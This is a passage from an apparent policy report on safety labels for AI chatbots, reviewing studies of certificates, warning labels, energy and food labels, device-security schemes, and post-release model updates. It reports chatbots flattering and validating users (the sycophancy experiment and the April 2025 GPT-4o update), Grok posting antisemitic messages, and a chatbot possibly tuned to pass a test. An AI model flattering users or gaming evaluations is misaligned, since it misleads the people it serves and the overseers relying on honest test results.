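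The third group read that a mathematical proof guaranteed FinBot's correct functioning. Unlike a test, which covers only a sample of inputs, such a proof covers every possible one. It could show, for example, that an adviser would never recommend a high-risk portfolio to a client who wanted to avoid risk.

| Average rating | No information | Process certificate | Mathematical proof |
|---|---|---|---|
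| Trust in the adviser (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Dependability of the adviser (1 to 7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

Neither form of assurance increased trust. The small differences in the first two rows could easily be chance. People who read about the proof felt they understood FinBot better, but the researchers did not check whether they did. A label could leave people worse off if it makes them more confident without adding to their knowledge.

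The description of the certificate stated that the certificate did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly. Anyone who noticed this had little reason to trust FinBot more, so the certificate's lack of effect may have been a sensible response. The proof's lack of effect is harder to explain this way, because a guarantee of correct results should be worth more than a certificate about processes. But the researchers did not explain formal proofs at length, and participants had none of their own money at stake.

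Half the participants then read that the investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and half read that it had lost 3% a year. Those who read about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 on average, compared with 3.42 among those who read about a loss, although the text attributed the results partly to the market. A single outcome that depended partly on luck had far more influence than a certificate or a proof. Parents might likewise give more weight to one alarming story about a chatbot than to a grade based on thousands of conversations.

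Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, studied labels for people who choose AI models at work. They showed 16 interviewees two labels, modelled on the EU's energy label, that covered performance and energy use but not safety. The interviewees found the labels easier to understand than alternatives such as research papers and technical documentation, though they misunderstood some parts. One called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The interviewees' trust depended mainly on how usable the labels were and how credible the organisation behind them was.

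This is encouraging for labels aimed at businesses, but it is weak evidence of how parents would respond, because 11 of the 16 volunteers had trained AI models themselves and all 16 knew at least something about AI.

### Do labels matter most for moderately trustworthy systems?

A theory called the "trust tipping point" might explain why labels increased trust in some studies but not in others. It comes from research on website seals by Adam and colleagues (2020). Fischer and colleagues take it to mean that labels have the most effect on moderately trustworthy systems and less at both extremes. Tausch and colleagues take it to mean that labels increase trust only up to a certain level of trustworthiness. The two papers share an author, but their predictions differ for the least trustworthy systems.

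Bayes' rule gives a simple reason to expect the first pattern. Suppose a seal has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the reader knows this.

| Belief that the product is safe, before seeing the seal | After seeing the seal | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9 points |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points |

The same seal changes the reader's mind most in the middle row. In the top row, the reader still thinks the product is probably unsafe after seeing the seal. In the bottom row, the seal mostly confirms what the reader already believed. The effect depends on how safe the reader thought the product was beforehand, which can differ from how safe it is.

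For AI labels, the evidence for the theory is weak. So far, researchers have mainly used it to explain results they already had. A direct test would put the same seal on systems that people initially trusted a little, moderately and a lot. Tausch and colleagues used only one AI adviser, and people who had no information about checks gave it an average trust rating of 3.16 out of 5. That is close to the middle of the scale, so a seal should have had plenty of room to raise trust, but neither form of assurance did.

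### Trust in the right products

A company that pays for a seal wants customers to trust its product more, but a parent needs a label that increases trust in safe products and reduces it in unsafe ones. In the table, which uses hypothetical figures, 60% of parents would trust an unlabeled chatbot, whether or not it was safe.

| | Parents who trust a safe chatbot | Parents who trust an unsafe chatbot |
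|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 60% |
| Reassuring seal on every chatbot | 75% | 75% |
| Grades that reflect safety | 75% | 30% |

The seal and the grades each increased parents' trust in safe chatbots by 15 points, but the seal also made parents more likely to trust unsafe ones. An experiment that used only safe chatbots would have missed that effect and found that the two labels worked equally well.

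Psychologists have a standard measure, called sensitivity or d′, of how well people tell two kinds of thing apart:

d′ = z(share of safe products trusted) − z(share of unsafe products trusted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 30% becomes −0.52. With the seal, d′ is 0, the same as with no label, because parents trust safe and unsafe chatbots equally. With the grades, d′ is about 1.2.

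*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2026) used this measure to study labels on AI-generated images. Although these are not safety labels, the experiment is a good model for research on safety labels because it varied whether the claims were true. The researchers showed 1,354 people 24 social media posts and asked whether they believed each claim. Half of the claims were true. For both true and false claims, half of the images were AI-generated and the rest were made by people.

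The labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI-generated images, raising the rejection rate from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. They seem to have used the labels as a guide to whether a claim was true, although they had been told only that the labels marked images that might be AI-generated.

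Overall, sensitivity, or the ability to tell true claims from false ones, was 0.41 among people who saw labels and 0.47 among those who did not. The difference was small and only just statistically significant, but it is enough to doubt that the labels helped. An earlier experiment by Wittenberg and others found that labels reduced belief in misleading AI-generated images, but it tested only misleading images, so it could not have detected the side effects.

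Few studies of labels on AI systems have varied how good the systems were. Erlei and colleagues included both good AI systems and poor ones in their experiment, but they measured accuracy rather than safety, and they told participants much more about the market than parents usually know.

### Reading too much into certificates, scores and missing labels

People often take a seal for one property as evidence of others. In a 1999 study cited by Tausch and colleagues, Houston and Taylor found that the WebTrust seal led shoppers to expect better products, though accountants awarded it to online shops for their business and security practices. The robot maker Miko encouraged a similar mistake when it cited a seal based on a children's privacy law as evidence that its robots were safe.

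People who see a certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 may mistake an audit of a company's procedures for a test of its product. A parent who sees "certified AI" on a homework chatbot would naturally assume that someone had tested its answers. Nobody seems to have measured how many parents would assume this. Tausch and colleagues told their participants that the certificate concerned processes, but did not ask them afterwards what they thought it covered.

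People can easily mistake test scores for failure rates in ordinary use. In ImpactBench's stress test, models failed 46.9% of the tests for undesirable behaviour. A parent who saw only that figure might wrongly think that nearly half of all chats went wrong.

The same mistake can make a product look safer than it is for a particular child. Suppose a label states that a chatbot responds well to 99% of crisis messages. A parent might take this to mean a 1% chance that anything will ever go wrong. But the risk depends on how many such messages a child sends, and a child who sends 200 in a year would get about two bad responses.

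People have misunderstood percentages in weather forecasts for decades. Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. The standard meaning is that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow, but many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning. A percentage on an AI label will be just as ambiguous if the label doesn't state what it is a percentage of.

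People can also misread the absence of a label. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people tended to treat an unlabelled image as a sign that a claim was true. When the padlock was missing from the mock shop, the people who noticed became suspicious, but only about a quarter mentioned it. In the disclosure game that Jin, Luca and Martin studied, players were not suspicious enough of senders who reported nothing.

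A missing seal should worry a parent more when the certifier has examined more of the products on the market. If the strict certifier in the earlier example examined all 100 chatbots, only 51% of those without a seal would be safe. If it examined just ten, chosen at random, about 79% of those without a seal would be safe, almost the same as the 80% in the whole market. A parent looking at a chatbot without a seal can't tell which case applies unless the certifier publishes a list of the products it examined, including those that failed.

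## Whether labels change what people do

Almost all chatbot bills proposed in the United States would require a reminder that the user is not talking to a human or a warning about spending too long on the platform, according to ITIF, a technology think tank that opposes such mandates. People see these notices after they have picked a chatbot, so the notices can help only if they make people rely on it less or stop using it.

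### Warning people about a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether notices change what people do. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Earlier experiments had found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship.

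The researchers recruited paid participants online and kept those who had been in a dispute like one of four the researchers had described, such as one over excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each of the 2,610 people in the final sample discussed their own dispute for eight turns with the same chatbot, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about one.

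The researchers randomly showed each participant one of four screens. One had no label, and another had a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third had a banner warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth added that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The banner stayed above the chat throughout. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, judged how far they had been in the right, and said whether they should apologise, put things right or change something about themselves.

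The table shows how each group differed from the group without a label. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | AI notice | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08* | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08* | −0.11 | −0.11 |
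| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08* | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08* | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05* | −0.08* | −0.09* |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.03* | +0.06* | −0.01* |

The AI notice, the kind of label most bills propose, had no measurable effect on any outcome. The explicit warnings lowered trust slightly. The average person who saw the flattery warning scored lower on moral trust than about 57% of the people who saw no label, compared with the 50% expected if the warning had no effect.

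Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but do not reliably reduce its influence. Their results show a less clear difference than this suggests. The warnings' estimated effect on people's belief that they were in the right was nearly as large as the effect on perceived objectivity, although only the latter was statistically significant. The margins of error for the effect on that belief reach 0.19 and 0.20, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so a modest benefit is still possible. The evidence against a benefit for making amends is stronger, at least for the longest warning, where any improvement was probably below 0.09.

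Ibrahim and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Flattery may work through feelings rather than judgement, since people felt just as understood and cared for when they saw a warning. An earlier study of flattery between people found that compliments can influence people who know the praise is insincere. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but not suspect it in their own case. Or a warning may leave people feeling that they understand the chatbot, a feeling that other research has linked to heavier reliance on AI advice. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations, though the ratings fit the first one well.

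The experiment covered one model and one short conversation, and it recorded what people said they intended to do, without checking who later apologised. Many of the bills aim to protect children, who may respond differently from the volunteers. People might also stop noticing a warning after months of use, or repetition might make it more effective. Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of its influence a warning would have to remove. Marvel and Ju's study of political discussions, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, similarly found that warnings did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident.

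The drop in people's willingness to use the chatbot again may matter more than the researchers' conclusion suggests, because someone who switches to a more candid chatbot no longer has to resist the flattery. The participants could not switch because the experiment offered only one chatbot.

### How much money people give a certified adviser

In the FinBot study, Tausch and colleagues came closer to measuring a choice by also recording how much of the imaginary €100,000 people gave their adviser.

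| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about checks | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI with a process certificate | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI with a mathematical proof | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences between the three AI groups were not statistically significant. People's answers varied so widely that the €4,300 gap in average investment between the proof group and the no-information group has a margin of error of roughly €7,600. The gap in the medians is larger, at €15,000, but many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so the median can jump when a few people in the middle choose the next round sum.

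Tausch and colleagues found no reliable change in investment or trust when AI advisers carried seals. People did give more to the human adviser than to the AI advisers as a group, so the investment measure could detect some differences. The researchers suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people noticing, which could explain a rise in investment without a rise in trust, but a future study would need to test this.

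People rate certificates as more important than this experiment suggests they are. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when looking for a financial adviser. A company or government that asked people whether they wanted a safety label would probably get a similarly encouraging answer.

### What appliance buyers do with labels

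Researchers have studied choices between energy-labelled appliances for much longer. In *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, Newell and Siikamäki (2013) showed each of about 1,200 American homeowners one of 12 labels, assigned at random, and asked them to choose between water heaters. The heaters differed in price and running cost, so the researchers could estimate how much extra people would pay up front to save a dollar in running costs over the heater's life.

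A person who weighs both kinds of cost equally would pay exactly $1. But a dollar saved in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. How much less depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value. The researchers measured each person's discount rate separately, and it was typically 11%. They calculated the results with these individual rates and again with a rate of 5% for everyone.

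| Information on the label | Paid per dollar saved, own discount rate | Paid per dollar saved, 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly running cost | $0.80 | $0.56 |
| Official US label, with running cost and energy use | $1.04 | About $0.67 |
| Official US label and the Energy Star seal | $1.50 | $1.23 |

The running cost alone accounted for most of the labels' effect. Adding the cost range of similar heaters and the official label's yellow design made no significant difference. A European-style letter grade with the running cost had about the same effect as the official label with the seal. The seal and the letter grades both made people more likely to choose efficient heaters, but the people who saw them paid more than a dollar for each dollar saved. The label with the largest effect on behaviour therefore did not lead to the best financial decisions, although the extra efficiency may have been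 good for the environment.

A figure on a label can also be accurate on average and wrong for most readers. The official US label bases running costs on average household use and electricity prices. Davis and Metcalf (2014), in *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, calculated that a medium-sized room air conditioner costs $28 a year to run in Washington state and $316 in Florida. They asked 2,440 people to make three hypothetical choices between air conditioners, showing some people the national figures and others the figures for their own state.

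People who saw their own state's figures chose air conditioners that would cost them about $10 less over the unit's lifetime, counting both price and electricity. The saving was about $7 in the states with the lowest running costs and $23 in those with the highest. Average efficiency hardly changed, because people in high-cost states chose more efficient units while people in low-cost states avoided paying for efficiency they would rarely use.

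People who saw their own state's figures chose better, but few knew why. When Davis and Metcalf asked them which electricity price the label used, only 17% answered correctly, and more than half weren't sure. A label can therefore improve choices even when readers don't understand how its figures were calculated, provided the figures fit their situation. For the parent of a 13-year-old, a chatbot's results with users that age would be more relevant than its average across all users.

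These were choices on a screen, and Davis and Metcalf say they can't tell whether real shoppers would respond more or less. Real sales do suggest that the national figures work poorly. Energy Star air conditioners had a slightly smaller share of sales in states where cooling costs more, even though efficient models save buyers more money there. Buyers in northern states, where cooling costs less, may be richer, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that the label is at fault.

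The best evidence on real purchases comes from fridge sales. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, analysed about 137,000 purchases from a large American retailer. In 2008, the government tightened the requirements for the Energy Star seal, and hundreds of models lost it although the fridges had not changed. Buyers who relied on the seal should have lost interest in those models, while those who relied on running costs should have responded to local electricity prices. Houde used this difference to estimate how many buyers relied on each.

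| Household income | Rely on running costs | Rely on the seal | Use neither | Extra that seal users would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The amounts in the last column are in addition to the energy that a certified fridge typically saves. Some seal users may have valued the environmental benefit, but others may have thought the seal meant a better fridge. In a simulation that kept manufacturers' products and prices the same, buyers were a few dollars better off without the seal, because it drew some of them away from the more accurate cost figures.

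Nearly half of the poorest group used neither the seal nor the running costs. If AI labels follow the same pattern, the families with the least time or money to investigate a chatbot will also be the least likely to use its label. Houde could not see what buyers looked at, so the percentages are estimates from a statistical model of purchases.

Internet-connected devices are closer to chatbots, because buyers can't see how secure they are. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) found that a security label made people in the UK more likely to choose a hypothetical device and willing to pay more for it. Those participants weren't spending real money. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2023), 180 people had a financial reason to state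 the price they would really pay, and they still paid significantly more for better security and privacy.

Participants in the 2023 study paid the largest premium for a device that stored their data without identifying them. They paid the least for an extra login step, mainly because it was inconvenient. Parents and teenagers might similarly value a chatbot safeguard that works unnoticed more than one that keeps interrupting them. Neither study took place in a shop, where brands, reviews and discounts also influence what people buy.

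### How Chile's warnings changed breakfast cereal

A label can also help people who never read it, if it leads the company to improve the product. Chile provides good evidence of this. Since June 2016, packaged foods there have had to carry a warning on the front for each limit they exceed for sugar, calories, salt or saturated fat. The first limits for sugar and calories were 22.5 grams and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams.

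Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied breakfast cereal purchases by 524,000 regular Walmart customers in Chile. About 60% of cereals received at least one warning. The warnings caused only a small, temporary drop in demand for cereals that people already knew were sugary or high in calories. But demand for cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in both fell by 40% and stayed down. The researchers measured these beliefs by surveying 1,500 people in Argentina, so they only approximate what Chilean shoppers believed.

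Manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the warnings, often bringing products just below a limit, much as US fridges cluster at the Energy Star threshold. Sugar concentration fell by 11.5% and calorie concentration by 2.8%. Cereals without warnings also became 5.5% more expensive relative to those with warnings.

To separate these effects, Barahona, Otero and Otero built a model of the market and simulated the law with and without a response from manufacturers.

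| What manufacturers can change | Benefit to shoppers, as a share of cereal spending |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% |
| Prices | About 1.0% |
| Prices and recipes | 1.8% |

Recipe changes therefore made the benefit about 70% larger than if manufacturers had not responded. The amounts are modest, since the average customer spent $25 a year on cereal at Walmart and a 1.8% benefit is worth about 45 cents. *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2024) looked at more food categories and found that people's sugar intake fell by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%. Manufacturers changed recipes much more in some categories than in others, probably because some recipes are cheaper to change.

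The law also banned foods with warnings from being sold in schools or advertised to children under 14. Manufacturers therefore had reasons to change their recipes besides shoppers' reactions to the warnings.

In the simulations, a stricter limit than the one that informed shoppers best gave manufacturers more reason to improve their recipes. The stricter limit cut sugar intake by a further 38% and raised the benefit to shoppers by 20%.

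### Could this work for chatbots?

Chile's cereal makers had a reason to remove sugar because doing so could get rid of a warning. A compulsory AI notice gives a chatbot company no such reason to make its chatbot safer, since the notice stays either way. A chatbot label could have the effect that Chile's warnings had only if it depended on how the product behaves.

A small group of attentive customers might be enough to make a company improve its product. Suppose a chatbot has ten million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and a poor grade drives away 1% of them. The company loses 100,000 subscribers and $24 million a year. If it could earn a better grade by spending $5 million on better crisis responses, it would have a good reason to do so, and the other 99% would also benefit. But a free chatbot would lose less money per user, and a company could avoid a poor grade altogether if the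 label were voluntary.

Barahona, Otero and Otero found that food labels work better when manufacturers can improve a product without changing its taste much. Some chatbot failures seem to fit this condition, since most users would hardly notice if a chatbot became better at referring people in a crisis to a helpline. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots to those that challenge them, so a company that made its chatbot more candid could lose more customers than the better grade brought in.

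A cereal's sugar content is easier to verify than the quality of a chatbot's advice. Cutting sugar to get below a label's limit changes what people eat, but a chatbot might score better only because the company tuned it to the test.

Labels can also work by helping people choose, but many people don't choose their chatbot. A pupil may have to use the one the school bought, and a bank's customers get the one in the bank's app. A label could still help the school, because an official who picks a chatbot for 5,000 pupils has good reason to spend an afternoon on details that few parents would read.

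People who do choose may see the label too late. Singapore's short safety statement, for example, appears when someone first opens a chatbot. By then, a teenager has probably heard about it from friends and installed the app, and may already have an account. Leaving becomes harder once the chatbot holds a year of conversations. The information card should be online before someone first opens the chatbot, but only people who look for it will see it.

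The Chilean results also suggest that a label changes choices mainly when it surprises people. A poor grade could therefore change far more minds about a homework chatbot that parents thought was safe than about an obscure companion app with alarming reviews.

### Do labels create false security?

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels may offer "a false sense of protection", but their experiment didn't measure whether people felt protected. If the warnings had made people careless, we would expect participants to be more convinced that they were in the right. The estimates instead suggest a slight decrease, and the margins of error allow for an increase of at most 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations. The experiment shows no sign that the warnings did harm, though they may have done little good.

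Labels could give lawmakers a false sense of security, since they might require a banner and then feel that they had dealt with the problem. ITIF similarly predicts that warnings will become "a meaningless box for platforms to check", much like the cookie banners that people click away without reading, but it offers no measurement of this for chatbots. In the experiment, enough people noticed the explicit warnings to lower average trust, though the banner stayed in view and the conversation was short.

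ITIF and the researchers agree that warnings are not enough, but they disagree about what to do instead. ITIF opposes laws against sycophantic chatbots, partly because users like these chatbots and partly because sycophancy is hard to define. Ibrahim and colleagues want developers to change the models, for example by having a chatbot ask questions or offer several perspectives before it takes the user's side.

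Reassuring labels are more likely than warnings to create a false sense of security, as the browser padlock did on phishing sites. The evidence that labels on AI products do this is much weaker. People who read about FinBot's mathematical proof felt that they understood it better, but they did not invest significantly more. Tausch and colleagues also expected bad results to damage people's trust more when the adviser had a certificate or a proof, but found no clear evidence of this. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people did not hand more decisions to AI when they saw accuracy scores that were sometimes wrong.

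No study appears to have measured whether parents supervise a child less when a chatbot has a safety seal. If they do, the seal could cancel out some or all of the benefit of a safer product. Suppose a chatbot without a seal gives a child ten harmful replies a year, and a parent who reads the transcripts every week notices half of them, leaving five unnoticed. A safer chatbot with a seal gives only six, but if the parent stops reading the transcripts, all six go unnoticed. If the parent reads them half as often and notices a quarter of the harmful replies, an average of 4.5 go unnoticed, slightly fewer than the five without a seal.

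## Keeping a label true after release

A parent who reads fewer of a child's chatbot transcripts because the chatbot has a safety seal needs the seal to stay true for as long as the child uses it. A fridge's label still applies after purchase because the fridge has the same design as the one tested. But a chatbot runs on the company's servers, and the company can change it overnight for everyone, including people who chose it for its seal.

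The company can retrain or replace the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation, or loosen the filters that block some messages. It can also add features, such as a memory, that did not exist during testing. Any of these changes could make the product safer or less safe, and the product's name often stays the same.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

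On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was far more sycophantic than the previous one. OpenAI later admitted that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

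OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it.

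A safety grade from March 2025 would have been wrong for about four days. The fault was short-lived because it was easy to notice, and users posted examples within hours. A fault that appeared only when teenagers asked about dieting might have lasted for months.

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed a change to the code that supplied Grok's instructions and said the underlying model was not involved. The change had been live for 16 hours.

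Even if harmful updates are rare, the risk adds up. Suppose a company updates its chatbot every month, and each update has a 3% chance of making the chatbot clearly less safe than its label suggests. After n months, the chance that at least one update has done this is 1 − 0.97ⁿ.

| Time since the test | Chance of at least one such update |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% |
| 3 months | 9% |
| 1 year | 31% |
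| 3 years | 67% |

The 3% figure is hypothetical, but monthly updates are plausible. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

### When Singapore's card should change

IMDA asks deployers to update the information card "within a reasonable time" when something meaningfully changes what the chatbot can do or how safe it is. This includes causes outside the chatbot, such as a risk the deployer discovers only after release.

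| Consider an update | An update may not be necessary |
|---|---|
| A different underlying model that significantly changes reasoning or answers on sensitive topics | A newer version of the same model, with no significant change in capabilities or safeguards |
| Filters that intervene much more or much less | Routine security patches and faster responses |
| New features, such as image generation or web browsing | A new visual design that leaves the core behaviour alone |
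| Widespread use for a high-risk purpose the deployer did not plan for | |

IMDA encourages deployers to review the card periodically, for example once a year, even if nothing has changed. The card could also show when it was last revised and, if the chatbot has version numbers, which version it describes.

These categories are sensible, and a rule that required a new card for every software patch would give readers too many revisions to follow. But IMDA leaves the deployer to interpret words such as "significant" and "much less". If a filter used to catch 95% of dangerous replies and now catches 85%, a company could call that a modest change, even though the share that gets through has tripled from 5% to 15%.

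The April 2025 update would probably have fallen in the right-hand column when OpenAI released it, because it was a newer version of the same model and the company expected little to change. A deployer can only judge an update by the tests it has run, so the rule doesn't catch faults that nobody thought to test for. A bank or an airline that builds on another company's model knows even less. IMDA says model providers should give deployers up-to-date information, but the guidelines are voluntary for providers too.

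Readers also can't tell from an old revision date whether anyone still checks the card. A card may show a date from two years ago because its deployer reviews it every March and has found nothing to correct, or because its deployer has forgotten it. Adding the date when someone last checked the card against the product would let readers distinguish the two cases.

### Four levels of device security

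Makers of internet-connected devices have dealt with this problem for longer. A camera that leaves the factory secure becomes insecure when somebody finds a flaw in its software, so its label has to cover what the manufacturer does afterwards.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020 for Wi-Fi routers and smart-home hubs, and later extended it to consumer devices generally. The label shows one of four levels, each including the requirements of the levels below it.

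| Level | What the product adds | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as no shared default password and a way to receive software updates | Manufacturer's declaration |
| 2 | Secure design, including an assessment of likely threats during development | Manufacturer's declaration |
| 3 | No common known flaws in the software | Analysis by an approved laboratory |
| 4 | Resistance to attempts to break in | Attacks by an approved laboratory |

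The scheme therefore combines a self-declared label with an independently tested one, and buyers who know the system can tell from the level which they are looking at. After two years, manufacturers had put the label on roughly 200 products. It is voluntary for most devices, but since April 2021 Wi-Fi routers sold in Singapore have had to reach at least Level 1. Finland, Germany and South Korea have agreed to recognise it alongside their own labels, so a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat all the tests in each country. The agreement with Germany begins at Level 2.

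A label is valid only while the manufacturer supplies security updates, and for at most three years before it must be renewed. CSA can revoke it if the manufacturer breaks the scheme's conditions.

This label requires updates, because a device that stops receiving them gradually becomes unsafe. A chatbot label needs a more complicated condition, because the company must be free to fix a newly discovered way around its safeguards, perhaps within hours, but the same update could make the chatbot worse at something else. A promise to keep updating the product would be good evidence that the company cares about security, but much weaker evidence of how the chatbot will treat a distressed teenager next year.

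### A mark that no product carries yet

The US Cyber Trust Mark keeps information that may change in a public online registry, which can be updated after the product ships. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set out the rules in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). The label has a seal and a QR code that links to the registry. When the FCC proposed the scheme, it said the code would show how long the manufacturer guarantees support and whether security updates are automatic.

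In an interview for *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark* (Collins, 2026), Grace Burkard of the ioXt Alliance, the non-profit that now leads the scheme, said that accredited laboratories would test a product's mobile app and cloud services as well as the device. However, the rules exclude outside components that the manufacturer doesn't control. An AI toy that sends a child's words to another company's model might therefore earn the mark without anyone checking that model. Singapore's card can also leave the model out. The U.S. mark covers cybersecurity, so a parent could not use it to judge what the toy says.

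The scheme has taken much longer than its planners expected.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Biden administration announces the mark |
| March 2024 | The FCC adopts the order that creates the scheme |
| December 2024 | The FCC chooses UL Solutions, a product-testing company, as lead administrator |
| June 2025 | UL Solutions delivers recommendations on technical requirements and label design; the FCC opens an inquiry into its ties to China |
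| 19 December 2025 | UL Solutions withdraws |
| 13 April 2026 | The FCC chooses the ioXt Alliance to replace it |
| 27 October 2026 | The FCC asks for comments on the label's design, renewal and enforcement |

No product can properly carry the mark yet. In August 2026 the FCC conditionally approved two more of the administrators that will decide on manufacturers' applications, but administrators can't authorise the label until they have full approval (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators*, 2026). That requires accreditation for the scheme's standards and tests, which were still unsettled in late October, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. Collins reports that the FCC expects labelled products in shops by late 2027, more than three and a half years after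 the order.

The delay was partly political. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator*, reports that the FCC paused the scheme because UL Solutions had testing sites in China and a joint venture with a Chinese company. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said an administrator had to be "pretty clean" of such ties. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, thought the risk was easy to manage without a pause. Carr's concern had some basis, since a security mark is worth little if a hostile government can influence the laboratories. But the FCC had chosen UL Solutions only six months earlier, under a different chair.

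The work was slow for other reasons too. UL Solutions submitted its recommendations in June 2025, and FCC staff were still reviewing them when they chose ioXt in April 2026. In November 2025, an official at the Consumer Technology Association expected the FCC to ask for comments on technical requirements "relatively soon" (Friedman, 2025, *Consumer tech group anticipates next steps in IoT cyber labeling program*). Nearly a year later, manufacturers still did not know which security controls they would need.

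The scheme was vulnerable because it depended heavily on one organisation. The FCC had conditionally approved 11 administrators, but the rules gave one lead administrator the job of recommending standards and tests. The government does not pay for that work. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), the FCC says that the administrators will share ioXt's costs and that ioXt accepts the risk of a loss. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) reports that the questions now open for comment include what should happen when an administrator withdraws or loses its authority.

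A delay this long would be worse for an AI label. A standard for door locks and baby monitors is still useful after three years, but chatbot tests from March 2024 would miss most of what chatbots do now. If an AI label's administrator leaves or runs out of money after launch, the old grades may stay online, attached to product names that now refer to different models.

The FCC also has to decide how long a certification should last. A committee of stakeholders recommended five years, because more frequent renewals would burden manufacturers. FCC staff prefer three, and worry that a longer period could leave buyers with "outdated cybersecurity protections", according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). To renew, a product would have to meet the requirements in force at that time, including new ones. The FCC is considering more frequent checks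 for baby monitors, security cameras and products marketed to children. Three years would be far too long for a chatbot, but checking most often where a failure would do the most harm would suit AI products too.

### Legal minimum requirements

Under a voluntary labelling scheme, people who ignore labels can still buy the worst products. The United Kingdom instead set legal requirements for connected devices. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers may not use universal default passwords, must tell people how to report a security flaw, and must publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. Regulators can order a company to stop selling or recall a product, and can fine the company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

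The UK law requires manufacturers to publish a support period but sets no minimum length, so a manufacturer can comply by publishing a very short one. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix security flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Since September 2026, they have also had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

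The EU's law also specifies when a change after sale requires a new assessment, which Singapore's guidelines leave to the deployer to decide. The product must be reassessed if the change affects whether it meets the law's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The manufacturer makes the first judgement, but a national authority can overrule it and take the product off the market.

In the earlier example of 100 chatbots, 20 were unsafe. If a legal minimum removed 15 of those, a parent who chose at random would get a safe one 94% of the time instead of 80%, without reading anything. The minimum would not help that parent choose among the 85 that remained, but a label could, so the two work best together. Singapore combines them on a small scale for routers, with a compulsory first level and three voluntary ones above it.

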